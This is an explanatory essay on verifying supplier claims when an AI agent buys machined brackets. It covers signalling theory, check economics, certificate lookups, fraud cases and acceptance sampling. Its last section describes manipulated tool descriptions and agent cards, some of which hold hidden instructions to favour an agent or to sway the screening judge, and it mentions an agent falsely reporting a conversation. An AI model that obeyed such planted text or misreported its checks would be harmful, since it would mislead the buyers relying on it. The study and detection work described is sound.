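Capable sellers can set themselves apart by doing something that would leave incapable sellers worse off if they copied it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this succeeds. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Without the education, any worker gets 1. With it, a less productive worker ends up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a more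 productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, so the employer can tell the groups apart, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

Education works as a signal only because it is harder for one group to get than for the other. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A trial part is a good signal by this standard because a capable workshop can make one in an afternoon, while an incapable one may have to scrap twenty attempts or secretly buy the part from a competitor.

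A careful, well-informed email used to be a signal of this kind too. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widespread, workers who spent longer on an application tailored it more closely to the job, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. Increasing tailoring by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

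They also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived, and that employers turned to work histories instead. Their data also come from Freelancer.com, so the two studies cover the same marketplace and provide little evidence about machine shops.

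Still, the mechanism should carry over to suppliers' emails. A workshop once had to study the drawing before it could write about thin aluminium walls and clamping pressure, but it can now produce such a reply in seconds. A buying agent should therefore give almost no weight to how knowledgeable the email sounds. This may be difficult for an agent whose training text comes largely from a time when such knowledge was hard to fake.

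### When a supplier's word is worth more

A refusal is much stronger evidence than an assurance. In the bracket example, 2% of capable workshops and 20% of incapable ones say no, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1. A "no" lowers the probability that a workshop is capable from 60% to 13%, whereas a "yes" raises it only to 65%. Wolitzky explains that a seller with an interest in exaggerating can credibly admit to being the lowest type, because no other type would want to say that. A capable workshop might still refuse because it is fully booked or finds the order too small, but the buyer should look elsewhere in those cases too.

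Smaller admissions can also be informative if they put the seller at a disadvantage. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online bargaining interactions and found that sellers who listed an item at a round multiple of $100 received offers 8 to 12% lower but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Buyers seem to take the round price as a sign that the seller will accept less for a quick sale. A patient seller has little reason to imitate it, because the lower offers would outweigh the benefit of selling sooner. Similarly, a workshop that asks for five weeks when the buyer wanted three makes its quote less attractive, so its estimate is more believable than a promise of three weeks would have been, though it may still be optimistic.

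An agent can also look for questions on which the supplier's interests match the buyer's. In an example that Wolitzky takes from earlier research, a seller has two products and earns the same from either. The buyer will take one or neither. The buyer learns nothing from "Buy my product", but the seller has no reason to lie about which of the two is better. An honest answer raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, so both sides gain. The equipment maker's agent could ask which of two aluminium alloys the workshop machines more accurately. The answer loses its value if the workshop earns more on one alloy, and Wolitzky doubts that a seller with even a slight preference of this kind would stay honest.

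A claim is also stronger if the buyer can soon test it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes among economic models. In one, a seller can withhold information but not lie, and in the other, a seller can lie freely. A certificate number is close to the first extreme, since the issuer can usually confirm it within a day. The 0.05 mm claim is close to the second if the buyer has to pay before measuring anything.

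When a claim is easy to prove, a supplier's failure to offer proof is evidence against it. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. A workshop that regularly works to 0.05 mm will probably have measurement reports from earlier jobs. If a workshop claims that tolerance but ignores two requests for a report, the agent has reason to lower its estimate that the claim is true.

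A reputation at stake can make even an untestable claim credible. Spence notes that signalling costs matter most for people who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate statements, and Akerlof sees a brand name partly as a way for disappointed customers to retaliate, by no longer buying the brand. Suppose a false "yes" would earn an incapable workshop 12,000 euros. If there is a 90% chance that other customers would hear of it, and their future orders are worth 25,000 euros to the workshop, lying would cost it 22,500 euros on average, more than it would earn. But the workshop risks little if the disappointed buyer is a stranger whom nobody else will hear from, or if it can reopen next month under another name.

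A reputation also doesn't correct claims that are honest but too optimistic, and a platform's scores may measure ability badly. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including the reputation score, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the equipment maker saves 8,000 euros by using this workshop instead of its usual, dearer supplier. If the workshop turns out to be incapable, the company loses 30,000 euros: the 20,000 it paid in advance and 10,000 because its own customer's machine is late. With p for the probability that the workshop is capable, G for the gain and L for the loss, an order is worth placing on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

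p > L ÷ (G + L) = 30,000 ÷ 38,000 = 79%.

A "yes" brought the probability that the claim is true to 65%. Ordering on that basis has an average result of 0.65 × 8,000 − 0.35 × 30,000, a loss of 5,300 euros. An agent that orders because the claim is probably true therefore loses money on average.

Now suppose the agent first buys a trial part for 400 euros and orders the rest only if the part measures within tolerance. There is a 61.5% chance that the workshop is capable and passes, and a 3.5% chance that it is incapable and passes anyway. The average result is

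0.615 × 8,000 − 0.035 × 30,000 − 400,

a gain of about 3,500 euros. Most of the improvement comes from the bad orders that the company no longer places.

Decision theorists call the improvement from better evidence the value of information, an idea that *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when agents should question their users, traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). To put it as a general rule, let s be the share of capable suppliers that pass the check, f the share of incapable ones that pass, and c the cost. If the agent would otherwise not order, the check pays when

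p × s × G − (1 − p) × f × L > c.

The left side is the gain from good orders that the check makes possible, minus the loss from bad suppliers that slip through. If the agent would otherwise order, the check pays when

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × L − p × (1 − s) × G > c.

The left side is the loss the check prevents by stopping bad orders, minus the gain lost when it wrongly rejects good suppliers. The next table starts from the 65% probability after a "yes" and changes one assumption at a time.

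| What changes | Probability needed to order | Order unchecked | Order only after a good trial part | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | −5,400 | +3,500 | Trial part |
| Gain and loss ten times larger | 79% | −53,900 | +38,200 | Trial part |
| Gain and loss ten times smaller | 79% | −540 | −14 | Don't order |
| 40% of incapable workshops pass the trial, not 10% | 79% | −5,400 | +290 | Trial part, barely |
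| The trial costs 4,000 euros, not 400 | 79% | −5,400 | −140 | Don't order |
| A failed order costs 500 euros, not 30,000 | 6% | +5,000 | +4,500 | Order unchecked |

The last row could describe a purchase where the contract requires the workshop to take back faulty brackets and refund the money. The fourth row shows the risk of easy tests. A workshop may pass by having its best machinist spend a whole day on one part, even if it can't make 500.

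The agent doesn't need a precise probability to use the rule. With the original gain, loss and trial, the 400 euros are worth spending whenever the probability is between 32% and 97%, so the company could be badly wrong about its initial 60% and still make the right choice.

Confirming the certificate is worth nothing if the agent is going to buy a trial part anyway, because the result can't change the decision. The probability is 90% with a confirmed certificate and 39% without one. In both cases the trial is worth buying, and the company should order if the part passes and refuse if it fails. The certificate is still good evidence, and it becomes useful when the agent has ten candidates and has to choose which of them to ask for a trial part.

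### Checking without losing the agent's speed

One objection is that this checking defeats the purpose of using an agent. An agent can gather fifty quotes in an hour, but a trial part may take a week.

The objection is right about checking everything. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, answer factual questions. It could look up information first, but each lookup reduced its reward. Looking things up every time raised accuracy from 23% to 58%, but the average reward was 0.213, slightly below the 0.226 for never looking anything up. The best method, at 0.293, gave the model an estimate of how likely it was to be right unaided and let it decide case by case. However, each lookup in this test took away between 35% and 90% of the reward. A trial part costs 5% of the gain from a good bracket order, so the case for checking is much stronger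 there.

Another of their experiments suggests that to choose well, an agent needs to know the probabilities and reason before answering. The model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could either pay to look inside a box or commit to one. It followed the best possible strategy 94% of the time when it knew the probabilities and 23% when it didn't. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because nobody could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities. But when the model had them and could not reason before answering, it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time.

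A buying agent therefore needs the probability, the gain, the loss and the cost of the check before it decides. The probability shouldn't be the agent's unadjusted guess. Ding and colleagues used the model's record on earlier questions to correct its stated confidence, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.03. A company could do the same with its purchase history. If only 65 of the last 100 suppliers that its agent rated at 90% delivered usable goods, the company would treat a 90% rating as 65%.

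An agent should check more carefully when more is at stake and when a purchase is harder to undo. It can reorder printer paper without checking anything if the shop accepts returns, but a purchase like the brackets can justify a week's delay for a check. Even then, the trial part isn't worthwhile if waiting for it costs the company more than about 3,500 euros.

Some checks take almost no time. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that an agent should ask whether its evidence is ready for the decision, and distinguishes between acquiring missing evidence, rearranging existing evidence and probing a system to see how it responds. Setting the quotes side by side is a rearrangement that takes seconds, much less time than a probe such as a trial part.

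The agent's speed also helps with slow checks, because it can run several at once. If it orders trial parts from two equally promising workshops on the same day, the chance that at least one passes rises from 65% to 88%. The average gain rises from about 3,500 to 4,400 euros after paying for the second part. The company also doesn't lose another week if the first workshop fails.

A rule based on stakes can fail when small orders add up. In the table, a trial part is not quite worth buying for an order a tenth of the original size. But if the company expects to place two such orders with the same workshop, one trial serves both and the average gain is about 370 euros. The company should therefore calculate the stakes from all the orders it expects to place with a workshop, and check again when the workshop changes its machines or staff. It should also check a few small orders at random, because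 a dishonest seller who learns the threshold can keep every invoice just below it.

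## How to check a supplier's claims

When a check is worth making, the buyer should start with the cheapest one, because if the supplier fails it, the buyer doesn't have to pay for the rest. Most of the free checks are lookups that an agent can do alone in minutes, and they show who the supplier is and which certificates it holds. But somebody has to measure one of the supplier's brackets to find out whether it can hold a tolerance of 0.05 mm.

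### Who the supplier is

In most countries anyone can search the company register, often for free, for a firm's legal name, address, directors and date of registration. The agent should compare these details with the quote and the invoice. If they match, a firm of that name exists, but the person writing the emails may not work there, and the firm may not own a milling machine. A fraudster can also pass this check by registering a real company, which costs little, so the agent should look at the registration date too. If a workshop advertises twenty years of experience but registered eight months ago, the agent should ask why, though the reason may be innocent, such as a change of legal form.

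Sanctions lists name people and firms that a government restricts trade with. The agent should search them for the workshop's owners and directors as well as the workshop itself, since a person on a list can trade through a company that isn't on it. Common names produce false matches, so an employee should decide what to do about a near match.

Bank details are harder to confirm because an intruder in the workshop's mailbox can answer any question the agent sends by email. Somebody has to phone the workshop and ask for the account number. The phone number should come from a trade directory or an older contract, never from the email or invoice in question. An agent with a voice tool could make the call, but a first payment of 20,000 euros justifies five minutes of an employee's time. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to tell payers whether the payee's name matches the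 account holder's. Neither step helps against a fraudster who runs the company and owns the account.

### Whether the certificate is real and covers the job

A certificate attached to an email is only the workshop's own statement until the issuer confirms it. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that ISO publishes the ISO 9001 standard but doesn't certify anyone. A certificate that names ISO as the issuer is therefore not valid. Certification bodies audit firms and issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies.

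The quickest way to check a certificate is to look it up in IAF CertSearch, a database created by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies. Johnston (2025) reports in *IAF CertSearch API* that it holds more than 3.2 million certificates from over 2,400 certification bodies. Since April 2025, a company's software has been able to query the database directly and receive an alert when a certificate expires or the issuer withdraws it, but this requires an enterprise account. According to the database's help pages, anyone can look up three certificates a day without an account, or 30 with a free account.

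The database includes certificates that are no longer valid, so the agent has to check the entry's status and expiry date first. The scope lists the activities that the certificate covers, and a certificate for trading in metal goods doesn't cover machining. The entry also lists the certified locations, which may include the sales office but not the workshop that would make the brackets.

A certificate's absence from IAF CertSearch doesn't prove that it is forged. The database leaves out product certificates and certificates from unaccredited certifiers, and German certifiers don't have to list theirs. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that publishing a client's certificate there without the client's written consent may breach the certifier's duty of confidentiality. If a certificate isn't listed, the agent should write to the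 certifier. A German certifier may ask why the buyer wants to know, although DAkkS lets certifiers agree with their clients that having the certificate number is reason enough.

Accreditation logos are currently a poor guide to whether a certificate is genuine. The IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its *GA Resolutions* record an agreement in principle to transfer the database to its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation. The certifier DEKRA explains in its *Transition to the Global ACI Accreditation Mark* (2026) that the successor's mark will replace the old ones over time. An agent that rejected every certificate with an old mark would therefore reject many genuine ones.

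All these lookups only confirm that a certifier once found the firm's processes in order, so they don't replace a trial part.

### Sixty thousand engine parts with forged papers

Forged certificates are easy to make and can go unnoticed for years. *The Currency of Credibility* (Ramaley, 2021) reports that many companies produced fake ISO certificates in 2020 to sell protective equipment to governments during the pandemic. A longer fraud involved AOG Technics, a British aircraft parts dealer. It was a limited company with a real director, so a search of the company register would not have raised suspicion.

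The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how a company director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, sold over 60,000 engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023 with forged release certificates, which guarantee that a part is airworthy. Zamora altered genuine certificates on a home computer and made false shipping records to suggest that the parts came straight from manufacturers. Customers also received emails and documents signed by sales and quality managers who did not exist. Airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, partly because they had to ground aircraft.

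The fraud came to light because staff at TAP Air Portugal's maintenance company noticed in June 2023 that a damper, a component that reduces vibration, was worn although its papers described it as new. Petersen (2023), in *Fake Boeing and Airbus Engine Parts Found*, reports that TAP raised this with Safran, which makes the engine with General Electric. Safran quickly found that the signature did not belong to any of its employees and that the order numbers were wrong.

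Any earlier customer could have emailed Safran the same question. *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, a notice from the European aviation regulator EASA, reports that in every confirmed case the organisation named on the certificate said it had not issued it. In a smaller case that EASA published, a parts dealer was planning to buy an engine blade based on a maintenance company's certificate. When asked before the purchase, the company replied that it had never issued one.

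An agent can send the issuer such a question before every order. It has to find the address itself, because a supplier that invents a quality manager can also invent a contact at the certification body.

### References and trial parts

References from previous customers are free but take a few days to get. The workshop will name customers who are happy with it, and a dishonest one may name friends, so a customer the agent finds on its own, for example through a trade magazine, is a better source. Asking "How many parts did you measure, and how many were out of tolerance?" helps the agent judge whether the customer would have noticed a problem. It is more useful than "Were you satisfied?", which customers may answer yes to out of politeness. An agent can write these emails and compare the answers by itself, but even an honest reference only describes past work.

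A trial part is the first check that produces evidence about the metal itself. The buyer should measure the part or send it to a laboratory it chooses, because a measurement report from the workshop is just another claim by the supplier. A workshop can still pass by submitting its best machinist's work or a part made by a competitor, though asking for five parts instead of one makes this more expensive.

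First-article inspection reduces this problem by testing the process that will make the order. The workshop sets up its machine for the full run, makes one bracket and stops. Somebody then checks it against every dimension on the drawing before the workshop makes the other 499. For US government purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.3* (2026) suggests such a test when a contractor has not supplied the product before, when its process has changed, when production has stopped for a long time or when an earlier delivery developed a problem. Officials must first weigh the delay and cost against the risk of going without the test, and consider cheaper methods.

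Two of these rules would suit the bracket order well. Until the government approves the first article, the contractor normally buys material and starts production at its own risk, so it has a reason to wait. The contract can also require the contractor to make the first article and the rest at the same facility, so buying one perfect part from elsewhere would be a breach. The inspection still can't show that bracket number 400 will be as good as the first, because cutting tools wear and operators change.

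### How many brackets to measure

A buyer can check a supplier's claims about parts through acceptance sampling, which means measuring some of the delivered parts and then accepting or rejecting the whole lot. The US military first used it for bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Testing a bullet used it up, so the military couldn't test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle.

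If a share p of the brackets is defective, a bracket drawn at random is good with probability 1 − p, and n such brackets are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one defect is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of brackets that are defective | 1 measured | 5 measured | 20 measured | 59 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
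| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The column for one bracket also shows that a workshop that gets 5% of its brackets wrong will pass a one-part trial 95% of the time, so a single trial part can reveal little. The earlier calculation assumed that only 10% of incapable workshops pass. That is realistic for workshops that rarely hold the tolerance, but far too low for those that usually do.

The formula is exact only when the delivery is very large compared with the sample. In a crate of 500 with 25 bad brackets, 56 measurements are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the formula slightly overestimates the number needed.

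NIST stresses that the purpose of sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality. If five of the 500 brackets are bad, a sample of 59 will miss all of them more than half the time. A company whose customer can't tolerate even one bad bracket should measure all 500. If the company can tolerate five, the sample will often contain a defect even though the crate is acceptable. The company should decide in advance what to do in that case. Measuring the rest of the crate is usually better than sending back 500 brackets because of one.

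These percentages hold only if the sample is random. If the workshop chooses the 59 brackets, it can measure the whole batch and send 59 of the 475 good ones, and the buyer's chance of finding a defect falls from 95% to zero. An honest sample can also mislead. Tool wear may spoil only the last brackets of the run, which lie together at one end of the crate, and an employee who takes the top layer may miss them all.

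An agent can't measure the brackets, but it can use a random number generator to pick 59 positions by layer, row and place, and send the list to the employee who opens the crate. The workshop shouldn't see the list before it packs. The workshop may already have its 20,000 euros when the crate is opened, so the sample limits the loss only if the contract lets the company reject the crate.

### When the supplier does the testing

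Many buyers rely on a supplier's own test results to save the cost of measuring. Customers of Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company that made aluminium extrusions, did this for 19 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* explains that the tests measured strength by pulling a metal sample until it broke. From about 1996, a plant manager led a scheme in which failing numbers were changed by hand to passing ones before employees typed them onto certificates. Later, the testing laboratory's supervisor altered results in the computer system. The supervisor also told employees to run the testing machines too fast or cut the samples wrongly, so even the machines' original readings were unreliable.

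Asking the issuer would not have exposed this fraud, because the certificates really did come from Sapa. References would not have exposed it either, because Sapa had hundreds of customers, and those who had only read the certificates could have recommended it sincerely. To detect the fraud, a customer would have had to pick pieces at random from its own deliveries and have another laboratory test them. If 5% of the pieces had been too weak, testing 20 from each of three deliveries would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one weak piece.

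NASA said it could not retest every component, so it paid for suppliers to test and certify some of them. NASA blames extrusions from one supplier, Sapa, for two failed rocket launches, in 2009 and 2011, which cost more than $700 million. Sapa admitted falsifying the certificates but disputes that its metal caused the failures, and no court has decided whether it did.

Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals group, had a similar scandal in 2017. In *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee's Investigation* (2018), the company admits that staff changed inspection data to meet customers' specifications and invented results for products that nobody had measured. It found this through inspections by its own divisions and an emergency audit by its head office. It lists accepting orders that its production capacity did not match as one of the direct causes. A supplier can therefore overestimate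 what it can make when it takes an order, then commit fraud when the first parts fail inspection.

The misconduct extended to Kobelco Research Institute, a Kobe Steel group company whose services include corrosion analysis. A buyer who asks for an outside test report should therefore find out who owns the laboratory. As remedies, Kobe Steel promised to automate testing, reduce the number of results that one person enters by hand, and accept orders only after looking at how much its products vary. The equipment maker's agent can also check for variation by asking the workshop for every reading from a recent run, with dates, because a single "within tolerance" result doesn't show how much the parts vary.

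### Site audits and the auditor's pay

In a site audit, a person visits the workshop and can check whether the machine exists, whether the measuring tools have a current calibration and whether the records of earlier jobs match the parts on the shelves. A visit would probably have exposed AOG Technics, which EASA listed at a London business address while Zamora ran it from a home office in Surrey. But a supplier that knows the date can borrow equipment for the day, or show the auditor one factory and make the parts in another.

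The auditor may also have a reason to overlook problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to be qualified and needed a new licence every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A proper audit at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

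The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system, with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

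The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other factories, without warning the auditors, to find out how honest audits were under the old system. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The false figures tended to be just under the limit. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard.

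Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors taking the better-paid work. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The result also comes from one state and one kind of audit. Firms seeking ISO 9001 certificates also choose and pay their certifiers, but accreditation bodies oversee those certifiers, so the share of false certificates could be much lower than 29%. Even so, it is fairly clear that a buyer should choose the inspector itself, pay a fixed fee that covers the work, and have somebody else repeat some of the measurements without notice.

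An agent can do part of this by choosing which measurements to repeat and comparing the two sets of figures. It can also look for readings that cluster just inside the limit, as the auditors' figures did in Gujarat. Clustering alone doesn't prove fraud, because a factory might aim to stay just within the limit. The researchers could rule that out only because they had the repeat readings.

### What an agent can't see for itself

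An agent learns about a workshop only through text or images, which somebody else has usually chosen. TAP's mechanics noticed the worn damper because they had it in front of them. An agent with only the paperwork would have concluded that the part was new, and so would a more capable model, unless it had thought to ask Safran.

Photographs once made up for some of this. Zamora needed genuine certificates to copy and some computer skill to make forgeries. An image generator can now produce a convincing picture of a milling machine, a calibration certificate or a gauge showing a good reading. Buyers sometimes ask for a photograph of the part next to a card with the order number, but a generator can add the card too. A live video call is harder to fake, though the supplier still decides where to point the camera. An agent should treat a supplier's pictures as further claims and give them little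 more weight than the supplier's word.

An agent needs a person or an instrument to collect physical evidence. A coordinate measuring machine, which touches a part at many points and records their positions, can send its readings straight to the agent. As the Sapa case shows, whoever operates the machine can falsify the result, so the machine should be in the buyer's building or an independent laboratory. If the agent finds a laboratory online, it has another unknown supplier to check. A small company can avoid this by having an employee choose one laboratory and telling the agent to use it for every order.

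Agents are well suited to repeating checks. An agent can look up a supplier's certificate on the day of each order, whereas an employee who confirmed it last year may not look again. Repeated checks matter because agents also act on old records without noticing. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the example of an agent that relies on outdated supplier data, cuts a factory's reserve stock and halts the production line. The agent should also save the evidence for each check, such as the database entry or the certifier's reply, because it could falsely report that a certificate was confirmed, just as the shop agent in *Project Vend* reported a conversation that never took place.

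### Checks for the bracket order

The table lists the checks in the order the equipment maker would make them. The 400 euros for the trial part come from the earlier calculation, and the other costs are rough assumptions. The table leaves out a site audit because it wouldn't pay for a single order of this size. After a "yes" and a good trial part, there is still about a 5% chance that the workshop is incapable. An audit that never made a mistake would therefore save about 1,600 euros on average by avoiding a loss of 30,000, and one that caught half of the incapable workshops would save 800. An auditor's day with travel could easily cost 1,000.

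| Claim | Check | Cost | Who does it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are an established workshop" | Company register and sanctions lists | Free, minutes | Agent, with an employee for near matches | No such firm, or a confirmed match on a sanctions list |
| "We are certified under ISO 9001" | CertSearch, then the certifier | Free, minutes to days | Agent | The certifier denies it, or it doesn't cover machining at this site |
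| "We have done similar work" | Two customers, one of whom the agent found itself | Free, a few days | Agent | A customer measured the parts and found many out of tolerance |
| "We can hold 0.05 mm" | Trial part | 400 euros, a week | Laboratory that the buyer chose | The part is out of tolerance |
| "Please pay into this account" | Phone call to a number from another source | Free, five minutes | Employee | The workshop doesn't confirm the account number |
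| "Our machine is ready for the full run" | First-article inspection | 150 euros, two days | Same laboratory | Any dimension is wrong; the workshop corrects the set-up before making more |
| "We deliver in three weeks" | Agreed date for the first article, about a week after the order | Free | Agent | The first article is several days late; the agent asks for a new date and contacts the usual supplier |
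| "All 500 are within tolerance" | 59 brackets drawn at random | Half a day's work | Employee with a gauge; the agent draws the positions | One bracket is out of tolerance; the employee measures the rest before the company accepts any |

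## How to check what other AI agents and tools say they can do

The equipment maker also has to get its 500 brackets from the workshop to its own factory. Suppose its agent finds another company's AI agent that offers to quote, book and track road freight. That offer is a self-report like the workshop's, but it is much faster and cheaper to test. A trial bracket takes a week and costs 400 euros, while an agent can send a freight service a hundred test questions in an hour for a few euros. The result goes out of date sooner, though, because a software company can change the model behind its agent overnight without telling anybody, while a workshop rarely replaces its milling machine.

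### What a card or tool description contains

A company publishes its agent card as a text file in a fixed format, usually at a standard address on its website. Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol defines 14 fields for the card and requires eight of them (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026, *We Have All the Cards*). The required fields include the agent's name, a description, the address for requests and a list of skills, which the publisher describes in ordinary language. The publisher can also add sample requests, the name of its organisation, the login methods it accepts and a digital signature.

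A model receives an MCP tool's name, its server's name, a description and a parameter schema, according to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026). The schema lists the inputs that the tool accepts, such as a weight and a postcode. The model doesn't receive the tool's code.

An agent collects cards from addresses that a person or a registry gave it, adds their text to its context window and picks the card whose text seems to fit the task. No person has to look at the cards. A guide to A2A from the Agentic AI Foundation therefore tells developers that the sample requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

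Some entries on a card are easy to test. According to the same guide, an agent whose card doesn't offer push notifications (unprompted updates about a task) must answer any request for them with a specific error. But neither format has a field for how often the results are right. Mittal points out that a skill is either listed or not, so a reliable agent and an overconfident one can publish the same card. The freight agent's card would look the same whether the agent quoted the right price 99% of the time or 60%.

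The formats leave this out because they were designed to specify how one program calls another. A single figure would also be hard to interpret, because an agent that quotes correctly for shipping pallets within Germany may do much worse with an oversized crate to a Greek island.

### How wording decides which tool gets the work

Since the agent can judge only by the description, a publisher can attract more work by editing it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that worked identically, then edited one tool's description. When they added a sentence that called the tool the most effective one and asked models to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the other. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained made GPT-4.1 use it over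 four times as often. Combining several such edits made both models use it more than 11 times as often.

Reasoning before choosing a tool didn't help. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the tool with the boastful sentence in 87% of cases and the otherwise identical tool without it in none.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. They used tools that could all do the job and changed one ordinary feature at a time. They didn't test boasts, so their results don't show whether newer models are still swayed by them.

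The parameter schema had the largest and most consistent effect on which tool models chose. When the researchers renamed an email tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id", models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1 to 10% of the time, probably because the new name suggests an ID number. Models also used a tool more when its description explained the inputs, but its name mattered little. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models chose the first one listed at least 92% of the time.

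These choices did no harm, since every tool worked. The models also picked the right tool when only one fitted the request. When a user wanted to copy in a second person and only one email tool had a field for that, all five models chose it every time, even when it was listed second. The problem arises when tools differ in something the description doesn't show. A freight service with clear field names will still get work from agents even if a third of its quotes are wrong.

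*BiasBusters* (2025) defines tool-selection bias as a systematic preference unrelated to a tool's usefulness, and notes that shuffling the list of tools reduces the effect of position. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for one tool's wording. A company that uses ten approved services could have an employee write all ten descriptions, so that its agent never reads the publishers' text while choosing. This doesn't work for an agent that has to find new services, because it has to read the publishers' descriptions.

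### What a signature proves

The publisher computes an agent card's optional signature from the card's text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If an intruder takes over the freight company's website and changes the card but doesn't have the secret key, the signature no longer matches.

But the company can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about an agent's skills. Sapa's certificates had the same weakness. A signature is still worth checking because it ties the claim to a company that the buyer can look up and, if necessary, pursue, but it should not change the agent's estimate of how many quotes are right.

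### Screening cards for manipulation

In a study published in November 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. The probe would have missed cards that companies share only privately. Two people read all 310 and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included an instruction to recommend it above others.

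The researchers sort manipulated cards into ten classes of attack, in three groups:

- **Influencing the choice.** These cards contain hidden instructions, like the business descriptions in *Magentic Marketplace*, or inflated comparisons with rivals. Some address the software that screens cards and ask it for a good verdict.
- **Misrepresenting the agent.** The publisher lists skills that the agent doesn't have, or skills unrelated to its stated purpose. Several skills may also look harmless separately but give the agent dangerous powers together.
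- **Avoiding detection.** The publisher uses look-alike characters, large amounts of irrelevant text, misleading web addresses or incomplete entries.

Their screening system first checks a card's format and looks for simple warning signs. A separate language model, with no tools or memory that a malicious card could exploit, then judges the text. To test different models as judges, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the internet and made ten altered versions of each, one for each class of attack. The best judge, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the originals.

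That 1.7% is one card out of 60, so the true rate could be several times higher. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 14 (5.0%) of all 282 benign cards from the internet. It also caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, so more than a third of its 39 warnings were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 27 of the 28 but also flagged 73 benign cards, so a company that rejected every card it flagged would lose about a quarter of the legitimate agents.

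The choice of judge mattered even more on 260 synthetic cards, all manipulated. Nine judges with identical instructions detected between 25.8% and 92.3% of them. Several had difficulty with inflated comparisons, which look most like ordinary advertising. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of these, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini caught 31%. A company therefore needs to test its screening model before relying on it.

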